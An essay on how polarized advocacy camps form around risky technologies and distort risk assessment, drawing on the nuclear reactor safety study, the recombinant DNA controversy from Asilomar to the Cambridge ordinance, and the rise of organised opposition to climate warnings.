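# How polarized advocacy camps form around risky technologies and what this does to risk assessment

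## What advocacy camps are and what a risk assessment does

When a technology may do serious harm, the people who study it, sell it, regulate it and oppose it often divide into organised camps that distrust each other. This has happened over recombinant DNA, nuclear power, climate change, genetically modified crops and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Much of their fight over policy is about how likely an accident is, how many people it would kill, and how sure anyone can be of either estimate.

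In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a 1975 study, which had told the public that reactors were very safe. Days later, in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, John Taylor of the reactor maker Westinghouse said the commission had not withdrawn its endorsement and meant to use the study's methods more. Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said the case for proven safety had "essentially been demolished". Both men could cite the statement that Hendrie (1979), the commission's chairman, sent to Congress, in which the commission called the study's overall risk figure unreliable but supported wider use of its method.

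### Camps, clusters and parties

An advocacy camp is a set of people and organisations that press for the same policy on a technology and treat another set as opponents. People who dislike reactors but do not press for a policy together are not a camp. Neither is an engineering society that recommends a valve standard without treating anyone as an opponent.

Advocacy camps can divide people who share the same goals, and scientists can be on either side. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a food co-op in northern Indiana where biologists and other members alike wanted local food grown with few chemicals. They disagreed about genetically modified crops, which many of the biologists saw as a way to use fewer chemicals and other members wanted off the shelves. Some ecologists elsewhere shared those members' doubts. Scientists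 as a group were still more likely than the public to consider genetically modified foods safe. In a Pew survey published in January 2015, 88% of the scientists and 37% of US adults called them safe to eat.

Camps also employ their own scientists. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) reports that by the late 1980s, US environmental organisations and some groups of scientists had built up the staff to argue in the technical language regulators required, and that industry groups had expanded their own staff in response.

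Polarization is the movement of views into two or more separated clusters, usually with growing distrust between them. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of the word. Suppose ten engineers estimate the chance that a dam will fail this century. If their estimates are spread evenly from 1% to 90%, the range is 89 percentage points, but there are no clusters. If five estimate about 10% and five about 50%, the range is only about 40 points, but there are two clusters. A single survey can find such clusters, but repeated surveys are needed to show people moving into them.

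Party sorting happens when views on an issue come to match political party. For example, 50 of 100 voters might favour a technology and 50 oppose it, with both groups spread evenly over two parties. If one party later holds 45 of the supporters and 5 of the opponents, the voters are still split 50 to 50, but a voter's party now predicts the voter's view. Stanford News' *Party sorting to blame for political stalemate, says Stanford political scientist* describes a similar shift in the United States, where many Republicans still favoured abortion rights in the early 1990s and many Democrats favoured gun rights. According to Stanford Magazine's *Polarization Is Not the Problem*, sorting began at the top, among the parties in Congress, in the late 1950s or earlier. It hardly reached the electorate before the 1980s and remains much weaker among ordinary citizens than among donors and activists.

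Political scientists dispute whether the American public has polarized at all. Mason (2015) offers a possible resolution, with evidence that sorting increased hostility between partisan groups (social polarization) more than it made people's positions more extreme. If that also holds for risky technologies, distrust between camps can grow even when nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

### Facts, values and trust

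People who disagree about a reactor may disagree about facts, such as how often a coolant pump fails. They may accept the same failure rate but disagree about values, because one of them thinks cheap electricity is worth a small chance of a very large accident. Or they may disagree about whom to trust, in which case the failure rate cannot resolve the dispute because one of them does not believe the people who measured it.

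The National Research Council counted conflicting interests as a separate source of dispute, because the people who bear a risk are often not those who profit from it. In a survey of people who worked on environmental risk, a majority rated knowledge, interests, values and mistrust of experts each as a major source of controversy. More information helps with disputes about facts, but it can worsen disputes about interests or values by showing more clearly who stands to lose.

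Outsiders have trouble telling these disputes apart because the participants have good reason to present all of them as disputes about facts. American law often requires regulators to justify decisions on scientific grounds, so even opponents with other objections have an incentive to attack the science. Issues in Science and Technology describes the dispute over genetically modified crops as fundamentally about whether food is a commodity or part of a culture and an ecosystem. That is plausible for the organisers on both sides, but less so for a shopper who wants to know whether the food causes cancer.

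### A small risk assessment

A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is, how large it would be and how uncertain both figures are. The simplest version uses the formula in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, where the expected damage from an event is its probability per year times the damage it would do. Here is the calculation for an imaginary chemical plant where three things can go wrong.

| Event | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
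|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0111 |
| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0011 |
| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

The expected toll is 0.17 deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to treating an average like this as a full description of risk. The explosion contributes 0.1 deaths a year, and so would a machine that killed one worker every ten years, yet few people would call those the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the whole list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom up, which gives the points of what they called a risk curve. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also argues that averages are not enough for a decision maker who gives extra weight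 to the worst outcomes.

The probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the evidence on explosions is thin, and the analyst can say only that the yearly chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected toll then ranges from 0.08 to 1.07 deaths a year. This uncertainty also raises the average. If 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally plausible, the mean chance is 3.7 in 10,000, nearly four times the middle value, so an analyst who reports only the middle value understates both the expected deaths and the uncertainty.

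### Where judgement enters

The table counts only deaths. An analyst who added later cancers, evacuated towns or poisoned farmland might rank the three events differently, but could not decide by arithmetic which of these harms to include. The National Research Council described a broader dispute that also involved choosing which harms to count. People who thought technology was making life safer pointed to rising life expectancy. Their opponents replied that life expectancy figures cannot include a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

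Risk assessors must also choose their data. Paté-Cornell lists operating records, records from similar equipment elsewhere, tests, models and expert opinion. The designers of the first nuclear power plants had no operating record, so they drew on that of the navy's submarine reactors. Where several kinds of data exist, the camps may favour different ones. Issues in Science and Technology reports that, in debates over the benefits of modified crops, supporters cite surveys of farmers, which reflect real conditions but often have weak methods, while critics cite controlled experiments, which are rigorous but may have little bearing on ordinary farms. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, used the term "excess of objectivity" for this sort of situation, in which several sound bodies of evidence each support a different political position.

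The probability of an event that has never happened is even harder to estimate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a rule: after *n* operations without a given disaster, where *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. If a fleet of reactors has run for 500 reactor-years without a fatal accident, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/500, or about 1 in 167, for each reactor's yearly chance of one. To lower that limit to one in a million, the fleet would need three million reactor-years without a fatal accident, all under conditions like those in which the reactors will run in future.

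Large accidents are too rare for analysts to wait and count them, so they estimate the probability from the failure rates of parts. This leaves out any failures they did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list of accident scenarios and giving it a probability. Some critics took the omission as a reason not to build reactors, and Kaplan and Garrick replied that any alternative has unlisted failures too. That is true, but the risk from unlisted failures need not be the same for each technology. In 1981, coal plants had a far longer record than reactors, so there was less left to discover about how they could fail.

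The last consideration is the burden of proof. An assessor can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a real danger (a false negative), and reducing the risk of one error usually increases the risk of the other. If missing a danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the chance that the danger is real passes 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two people who agree that the chance is 30% can therefore want opposite policies because they weigh the errors differently.

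People disagree about whether such costs should also influence the research itself. Paté-Cornell wants the decision maker's preferences kept out of the estimate and brought in afterwards. But Issues in Science and Technology sets out the philosopher Heather Douglas's view that researchers should weigh the consequences of error when they set their standards of evidence. Its example is a reconstruction of past temperatures by the climatologist Michael Mann and colleagues. Steven McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, who criticized the reconstruction's statistics, worked mainly to avoid false positives, while the climate scientists Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann, who defended it, wanted to balance false positives against false negatives. Reporting a probability instead of a verdict leaves much of this choice to the decision maker, as Paté-Cornell wants. Researchers still make some of it themselves, because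 they must choose a statistical model before they can report a probability.

### What counts as distortion

With so much room for judgement, two careful assessments can differ widely without either being at fault. Kaplan and Garrick treat a probability as a measure of what someone knows, so analysts who know different things ought to give different figures. An assessment is distorted only when the conflict between the camps makes its estimate, or its stated uncertainty, differ from what the evidence supports. A distorted assessment can overstate or understate the risk. Assessments that agree can also be distorted, if everyone on one side narrows the same awkward uncertainty range so that the other side can't use it.

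The definition has two parts, and the second is much harder to show. The 1975 reactor study meets the first. The independent group that reviewed it could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but found that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", a finding that Hendrie passed on to Congress. The group attributed this to thin data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of putting numbers on single faults that disable several systems at once. All of these problems could occur in a study that nobody was fighting over. Kendall also suspected a motive. He said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the government had badly needed a reassuring report, though he did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. A motive of that kind is a reason to look for distortion, but showing that distortion occurred takes further evidence, such as a draft that changed under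 pressure or a method that the analysts applied only to unwelcome results.

### Five controversies

The five disputes differ most in how much anyone could learn from experience. In the last row, "the AI safety community" refers to researchers and organisations concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and "the AI ethics community" refers to those concerned mainly with injustice and harm from AI already in use.

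| Controversy | Main period | Feared harm | Main parties | Accident or outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 to early 1980s | Escape of an altered microbe that causes disease | Molecular biologists, the US National Institutes of Health, dissenting scientists, city governments | None at the start; no known outbreak since |
| Nuclear power | About 1970 to the present | Large release of radiation | Reactor makers, utilities, regulators, Union of Concerned Scientists, environmental groups | No known deaths from reactor accidents at US commercial plants by January 1979; major accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 |
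| Climate change | Late 1980s to the present | Heat, rising seas, damage to farming and ecosystems | Climate scientists, environmental groups, fossil fuel companies, conservative think tanks | Long temperature records and growing evidence of damage; little precedent for the warming still to come |
| Genetically modified crops | Mid-1990s to the present | Illness from food, ecological damage, corporate control of farming | Seed companies, plant scientists, environmental groups, organic farmers | 90-day feeding trials in rats, field experiments, farm surveys, decades of consumption |
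| Artificial intelligence | Mid-2010s to the present | Discrimination and other present harms; misuse or loss of control on a catastrophic scale | AI developers, AI safety community, AI ethics community, opponents of regulation | Many recorded harms from systems in use; no catastrophe of the feared kind |

Five cases cannot prove a general law. They were chosen because they became famous fights, so they cannot be used to estimate how often risky technologies produce camps. Industrial ammonia refrigeration, for example, can kill people but has no significant rival camps. The cases also differ in so many ways that five are too few to isolate the effect of camps. If risk estimates were less accurate for reactors than for recombinant DNA, the reason might be the camps, the money at stake, or the age of the industry.

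The five disputes are not independent of each other either. Environmental organisations that had fought reactors later campaigned about climate and crops, and people who work on AI risk have deliberately copied the recombinant DNA scientists. A likeness between two disputes may therefore come from imitation rather than a common cause. Most of the evidence is also American, and people in a country with six parties may sort into camps differently from people in a country with two. Comparison is still useful. One well-documented counterexample can refute the claim that conflict always inflates estimates of risk, and with a good archive a researcher can trace, step by step, how an argument between camps changed a particular number.

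## How recombinant DNA scientists decided who could judge the risk

In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (online 2016), the historian Susan Wright suggests that genetic engineering may be the best documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory, thanks to photocopiers and American open-government laws. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria with foreign genes might escape and spread disease. Nobody had good data on that risk, so much of the argument was about who was competent to judge it.

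### Boundary work

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, gave sociologists the term "boundary work" for arguments of this kind. He asked how scientists publicly separate science from non-science and what they gain by it, whereas philosophers had long looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else has. In his account, scientists do boundary work when they credit science with selected characteristics so that some rival activity falls outside it. He expected it in three situations. Scientists who want authority over another profession's territory stress how much better their own methods are. Those who want to keep authority to themselves expel rivals as "pseudo" or "amateur" scientists. Those who want to keep outsiders from controlling their work separate producing knowledge from using it, so that others are blamed for bad uses.

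One of his examples is phrenology, whose followers believed that bumps on the skull show how strong a person's mental faculties are. George Combe, their leader in Edinburgh, passed for a legitimate scientist until about 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that his claims were too vague to test. They also disagreed with him about who could do the testing. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and told his audiences to observe nature and decide for themselves. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get a chair at Edinburgh University. The British Association for the Advancement of Science also would not let him form a phrenological section.

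Phrenology was wrong, so finding boundary work does not prove that the excluded people had a valid argument. Gieryn did not accuse the anatomists of bad faith. He thought science is both theoretical and practical, and both open to all and dependent on experts, so scientists can choose whichever true description suits the occasion.

Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, applied the idea to government agencies. When an American agency writes a rule to protect health, its opponents expose the weak points in the science, and the agency must then put together a plausible scientific case for what it wants to do. Berkhout summarises Jasanoff's distinction between this "regulatory science" and research: researchers want original and significant truths, while regulators want truths that bear on a policy. Jasanoff adds, in *Judgment Under Siege*, that experts normally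 disagree on such questions. Officials, scientists and interest groups therefore compete over which parts of a decision to call "science", because outsiders have less say over those parts.

### The pause

Worry about recombinant DNA began among the researchers themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with bacterial genes. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that step. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a detailed history by a participant with a stake in the dispute. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder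 of medical research, for most of the dispute.

The debate also involved value judgments from early on. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, answered that the dead might include people who had no part in the experiments and would get none of the fame.

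That June, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, Herbert Boyer described using an enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards, and on the last morning the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, drafted the letter, which appeared in the journal Science in September 1973. They warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the Academy to set up a committee.

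The Academy put Berg in charge. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974, and in July the committee published a second letter. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. No government had ordered the pause. The committee members could have done the experiments themselves, which made their warning credible and also gave them a reason to want the pause to end.

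### Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them leading molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had settled the invitation list, which had about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. Nobody attended as an organisation's delegate, although the participants included researchers from General Electric, Merck and the drug company Searle. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the meeting by saying that the organisers had picked people for their expertise or involvement in the science. He told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

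The participants disagreed about who was an expert. On the second day, a panel under Richard Novick proposed strict, elaborate rules for working with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague had brought experimental evidence that K-12, the *E. coli* strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute regretted that the organisers had not invited ecologists who could take a global view.

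The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety. Fredrickson's day-by-day account lists no session on biological weapons, the ethics of altering human genes or commercial use. On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a grass-roots group of critical scientists. The signers, including the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

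The issues that Asilomar left out were still neglected long after the meeting, which lasted only three and a half days and understandably focused on safety. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in its early days, complains in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse.

Lawyers spoke on the third evening. One of them, Alexander Capron, later recalled on Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about the research. Another, Roger Dworkin, described lawsuits for negligence and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. Overnight, the organisers wrote a statement that most work could resume with safeguards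 matched to the estimated hazard, while some experiments should wait. When Berg called for a vote just before lunch, only four or five people opposed it.

The dissenters at Asilomar had not formed camps, and neither Watson nor Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had an organisation supporting him. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the statement and wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions. Lewis wanted stricter rules for animal viruses than the rest of his panel did, and wrote a minority report alone.

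### Two kinds of containment

The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for the most potent toxins, and assigned every other experiment two barriers: physical containment to keep bacteria inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would die if they got out.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
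| P1 | Good practice in an ordinary laboratory |
| P2 | Restricted access and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Inward airflow and work inside safety cabinets |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers and sterilised waste |
| EK1 | Standard K-12 bacteria |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12; at most 1 cell in 100 million keeps the foreign DNA going outside laboratory conditions |
| EK3 | EK2 bacteria that have also passed tests in animals or people |

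A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. If someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about ten cells might survive with the foreign DNA. The regulators could therefore accept weaker physical containment if the biological containment was stronger, and vice versa. To clone random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, a laboratory needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

The survival figure could be tested, but nobody knew how likely the ten survivors were to do harm. The guidelines ranked experiments largely by how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans, on the plausible but untested theory that DNA from a near relative was more likely to contain a virus that could infect people. The NIH acknowledged in its guidelines that, for now, the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on". A speaker quoted the phrase with approval that October in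 a debate in The Harvard Crimson, *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976).

The guidelines bound researchers with NIH grants. Private companies could ignore them.

### Cambridge

By April 1976 the Federation of American Scientists had identified three schools of thought in *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research*. The disagreement became a public fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*, the main speakers at the city council's hearing were Maxine Singer and Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, who defended the research, and Nobel laureate George Wald, his Harvard colleague Ruth Hubbard, and Jonathan King of MIT, who criticized it.

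Mayor Alfred Vellucci scheduled the hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Advocacy camps soon formed on both sides in Cambridge, and each ran a booth at a street market. A residents' committee warned that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion because death would be slower.

After a second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter kept by the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained how he chose its members. He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the council's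 problem arose from scientists' disagreement about the hazard, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable scientists without a settled view.

He instead appointed eight residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None did recombinant DNA research. They could hire consultants, inspect laboratory designs and demand reports from the universities' own safety committees. The Harvard Crimson reports that they heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

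The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead at P3 under the NIH guidelines with some additions, mainly that every P3 experiment must use EK2 bacteria. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, saw this as one more caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who supported the research, thought the result strict enough for P4 work. He and Wald still disagreed about the research, but both praised the board.

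The council passed most of the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to check their bacterial strains for purity, watch for escaped bacteria in workers' intestines and report unusual illnesses. Each university safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the public. Experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2 were illegal, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, a new city committee had to approve the change. Vellucci tried and failed to ban the research entirely. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, he then voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit to record that he hated it.

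Cambridge changed who judged the risk more than it changed the question. Sullivan had told the board to consider whether P3 research might harm public health within the city, so weapons, ethics and profits were outside its remit, as they had been at Asilomar. But the board was a fairly good test of whether outsiders could follow the safety argument. Hamilton had told Combe that an ignorant public could not see the finer points, but the Cambridge residents noticed that regulators might soon move some P4 experiments down to P3, and wrote the EK2 rule partly to guard against that.

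### Congress and Falmouth

Other cities were drawing up rules, and in the spring of 1977 the Time article *Doomsday* predicted a federal law that would also cover industry's laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have moved authority over the research from the NIH to a new commission.

Biologists lobbied hard against this. Harlyn Halvorson, the president of the American Society for Microbiology, coordinated much of the effort, and Wright used his telephone log as a source. More than a hundred scientists at that summer's Gordon Conference signed a letter of protest. Some who had called for the pause in 1974 now argued that they had exaggerated the danger, that the government already had enough power and that a law would create a costly bureaucracy. They could point to more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm. That record was still consistent with a risk as high as 1 in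 83 per investigation, by the surgeons' rule of thumb from the previous section.

Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator and one of the dissenters at Asilomar, circulated a stronger argument before publishing it. He and a colleague had found that bacteria could join foreign DNA inside their own cells, which suggested that the kind of recombination people feared already happened in nature. Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill in September, and Congress never passed a law.

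In June 1977, about 50 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether K-12 could become dangerous. Many were specialists in infectious disease, the group Anderson had found missing at Asilomar. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, wrote to Fredrickson on 14 July that they agreed unanimously on one point: adding foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Ten days later the New York Times ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The proceedings, with the papers and discussion that would let other scientists check the claim, did not appear until 1978.

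Gorbach's conclusion was narrower than the headline. Even if K-12 did not start an epidemic, it might harm a laboratory worker whose gut it passed through if it carried the gene for a hormone or a toxin. It might also pass its new DNA to a hardier strain. Some participants wrote to the NIH to object that the meeting had reached no such consensus about hardier strains, but their letters got much less attention.

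Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH ran the best known direct test. In a maximum-containment (P4) laboratory at Fort Detrick, the army's former centre for biological weapons, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours, into E. coli K-12. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection and looked for antibodies that would show infection. Live bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA infected no mice. Phages (viruses that attack bacteria) carrying two linked copies did infect some mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Supporters of the research emphasised the negative results. Critics replied that phages had turned out to be a new route of infection. The experiment tested one frightening scenario well, but it could not measure every way other genes might cause harm.

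The rules were loosened in stages. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) described an overflow crowd at an NIH meeting in December 1977 on whether to relax them. The first substantial changes came at the end of 1978, when the NIH's advisory committee also gained a broader membership. Most controls were gone by about 1982. By then, some of Asilomar's organisers had proposed abolishing the committee they had helped to create, as the ethicist LeRoy Walters recalls in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

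### Did evidence end the dispute?

Many biologists think the fear of recombinant DNA turned out to be excessive, because researchers did the experiments and nothing bad happened. Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, thinks caution was reasonable given what people knew in 1975, but that recombinant DNA later proved to pose no unique danger. He thinks the rules delayed research by two or three years at most.

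The later record on the hazard strongly supports him. Laboratories have since made millions of recombinant clones without a known outbreak. But most of that record did not exist when the NIH relaxed its rules, and some of the most relevant evidence predated them. Anderson had presented his data on K-12 at Asilomar. Fredrickson adds that Novick's panel had already made calculations much like those at Falmouth, but that the Asilomar meeting moved too fast for participants to absorb them. The polyoma team published in March 1979, after the first big relaxation, although the NIH knew its own results sooner. New evidence therefore explains only part of why opinion turned in 1977.

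Wright argues that the dispute ended because of the interests of governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public, and that the technical problems remained unresolved. Her earlier work traces how discussion of the hazards narrowed to the risk of an epidemic. In August 1976 specialists in gut bacteria met near Washington to discuss the hazards. They could have given equal weight to several kinds of harm, including harm to individual workers, but they concentrated on an epidemic, which the public feared most and which they felt best able to rule out. Scientists at Falmouth then answered the question about epidemics, and politicians and newspapers assumed that the answer covered the other harms too.

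The British case partly supports her emphasis on interests. Britain's advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 its policy differed from the American one although both countries had access to the same science. The difference shrank once British officials began to worry about losing a new industry to foreign competitors. Supporters of the evidence view can answer that regulators in both countries were learning the same facts. Rules loosened at about the same time in several countries, which fits either account.

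The Cambridge decision is harder for Wright to explain. None of the residents on the review board had a career in molecular biology, and they approved the research six months before the Falmouth meeting, after listening to its best-known opponents for hours. The board's narrow assignment fits her argument, but its decision suggests that there was a reasonably good case for allowing the work under strict containment, even without pressure from industry.

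Wright explains persuasively how the question became so narrow and why the answer spread so quickly. She gives less reason to doubt the answer itself, and Gorbach's conclusion about K-12 epidemics has held up so far. The distortion in 1977 was mainly in how uncertain the risk was said to be. Within ten days, a sound conclusion about one strain and one kind of harm had become a general reassurance about recombinant DNA technology.

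### The anniversary

In February 2025 a broader group of scientists, historians and others returned to Asilomar and took up much of what the 1975 organisers had left off the agenda. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons, pathogen research, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms beyond containment.

Commentators marking the anniversary disagreed about the original meeting. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, wrote that anyone who depends on insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and for Asilomar, because engineered microbes now make the drug. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, was much more critical, arguing that Asilomar's real legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. In his view, this protected their autonomy for a while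 but eventually bred distrust.

Hurlbut's long-run claim is difficult to test, since public distrust of biotechnology could have many other causes, including the conduct of companies. But Cambridge shows that distrust could arise only 16 months after Asilomar. It also shows that outside review could reduce conflict over the rules. The council that had split 5 to 4 over the moratorium voted 9 to 0 for the ordinance.

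## How climate warnings produced an organised opposition

The dispute over climate change has lasted almost four decades, much longer than the one over recombinant DNA, which faded within a decade. It has lasted partly because warnings from climate scientists and environmental groups provoked opponents who had money, staff and allies in government. Sociologists call such opposition a countermovement, meaning an organised effort that arises in response to a movement and opposes its aims.

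### How movements provoke their opponents

In *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, Zald (1979) compared a movement and its countermovement to nations at war. He argued that when one side mobilises, it helps the other do the same by threatening something its opponents value and giving them a definite target. People who dislike regulation in general have little to organise around until somebody drafts a treaty. Zald added that a movement that looks unbeatable may instead leave its opponents too discouraged to fight.

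Zald and Bert Useem developed the idea in a 1987 chapter. They thought a countermovement was likely when a movement seemed to be getting what it wanted but had not won an overwhelming victory. The two sides then try to make each other's work harder, for example by collecting damaging information or cutting off funds. They also attack each other's moral standing. They rarely try to recruit each other's members, because it takes so much effort.

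*Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a review of the field, summarises three conditions for a countermovement that David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out in 1996: the original movement shows signs of success, its aims threaten some group's interests, and the threatened group can find powerful allies. Broad aims create more opponents than narrow ones. A campaign to protect one stretch of forest upsets fewer people than one that seems to affect prosperity or freedom. Money alone is not enough to create a countermovement. Tobacco companies were rich and had an obvious interest in stopping American restrictions on smoking in public places, but popular opposition to the restrictions stayed weak and scattered, and many smokers supported them.

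Once both sides exist, each shapes what the other does. Meyer and Staggenborg expected the two sides' tactics to converge when one side dominates and one arena, such as a legislature, matters most. A visible opponent also keeps a movement's supporters from drifting away. The institutions that a movement targets learn from earlier campaigns as well. The sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen compared three campaigns against animal experiments, all by protesters with similar resources and tactics. The first campaign stopped the experiments. Later ones had less success, which Jasper and Poulsen attributed to research institutions that had begun to coordinate and advise each other.

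Almost any important movement has had some success and threatened somebody, so these conditions are easy to find in hindsight. They are more useful for predicting when opposition will grow. Researchers can try this on newer disputes, such as the one about AI, but climate has a longer record.

### The opposition forms

The American news media paid little attention to global warming before 1988. In June of that year, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had already begun. Coverage peaked between mid-1989 and early 1990. *The Climate Change Denial Campaign*, by Dunlap and McCright, lists the events that followed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its first report in 1990. The Rio Earth Summit took place in 1992, and governments met in Kyoto in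 1997 to agree limits on emissions.

Coal, oil, car and electricity companies stood to lose sales, and in 1989 many of them formed the Global Climate Coalition to lobby against mandatory limits on emissions. Many conservative activists feared that a treaty on carbon dioxide would give governments licence to manage the entire market economy, to which earlier pollution laws had posed little threat.

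The climate warnings redirected an old opposition as much as they created a new one. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, trace one strand of the older opposition to ranchers and miners in the western states who rebelled against federal land rules from 1979. Their successors, the Wise Use movement, grew from about 200 groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995, and several of its national organisations joined industry coalitions against the Kyoto treaty. Another strand came from public relations. A publicist who had helped the chemical industry respond to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, opened an environmental PR firm in Washington in 1973. By 1992 the firm claimed more than eighty of America's 500 largest companies as clients. Zald had allowed for this pattern, noting that beliefs against abortion were well established before the success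 of the movement for legal abortion turned them into an active countermovement.

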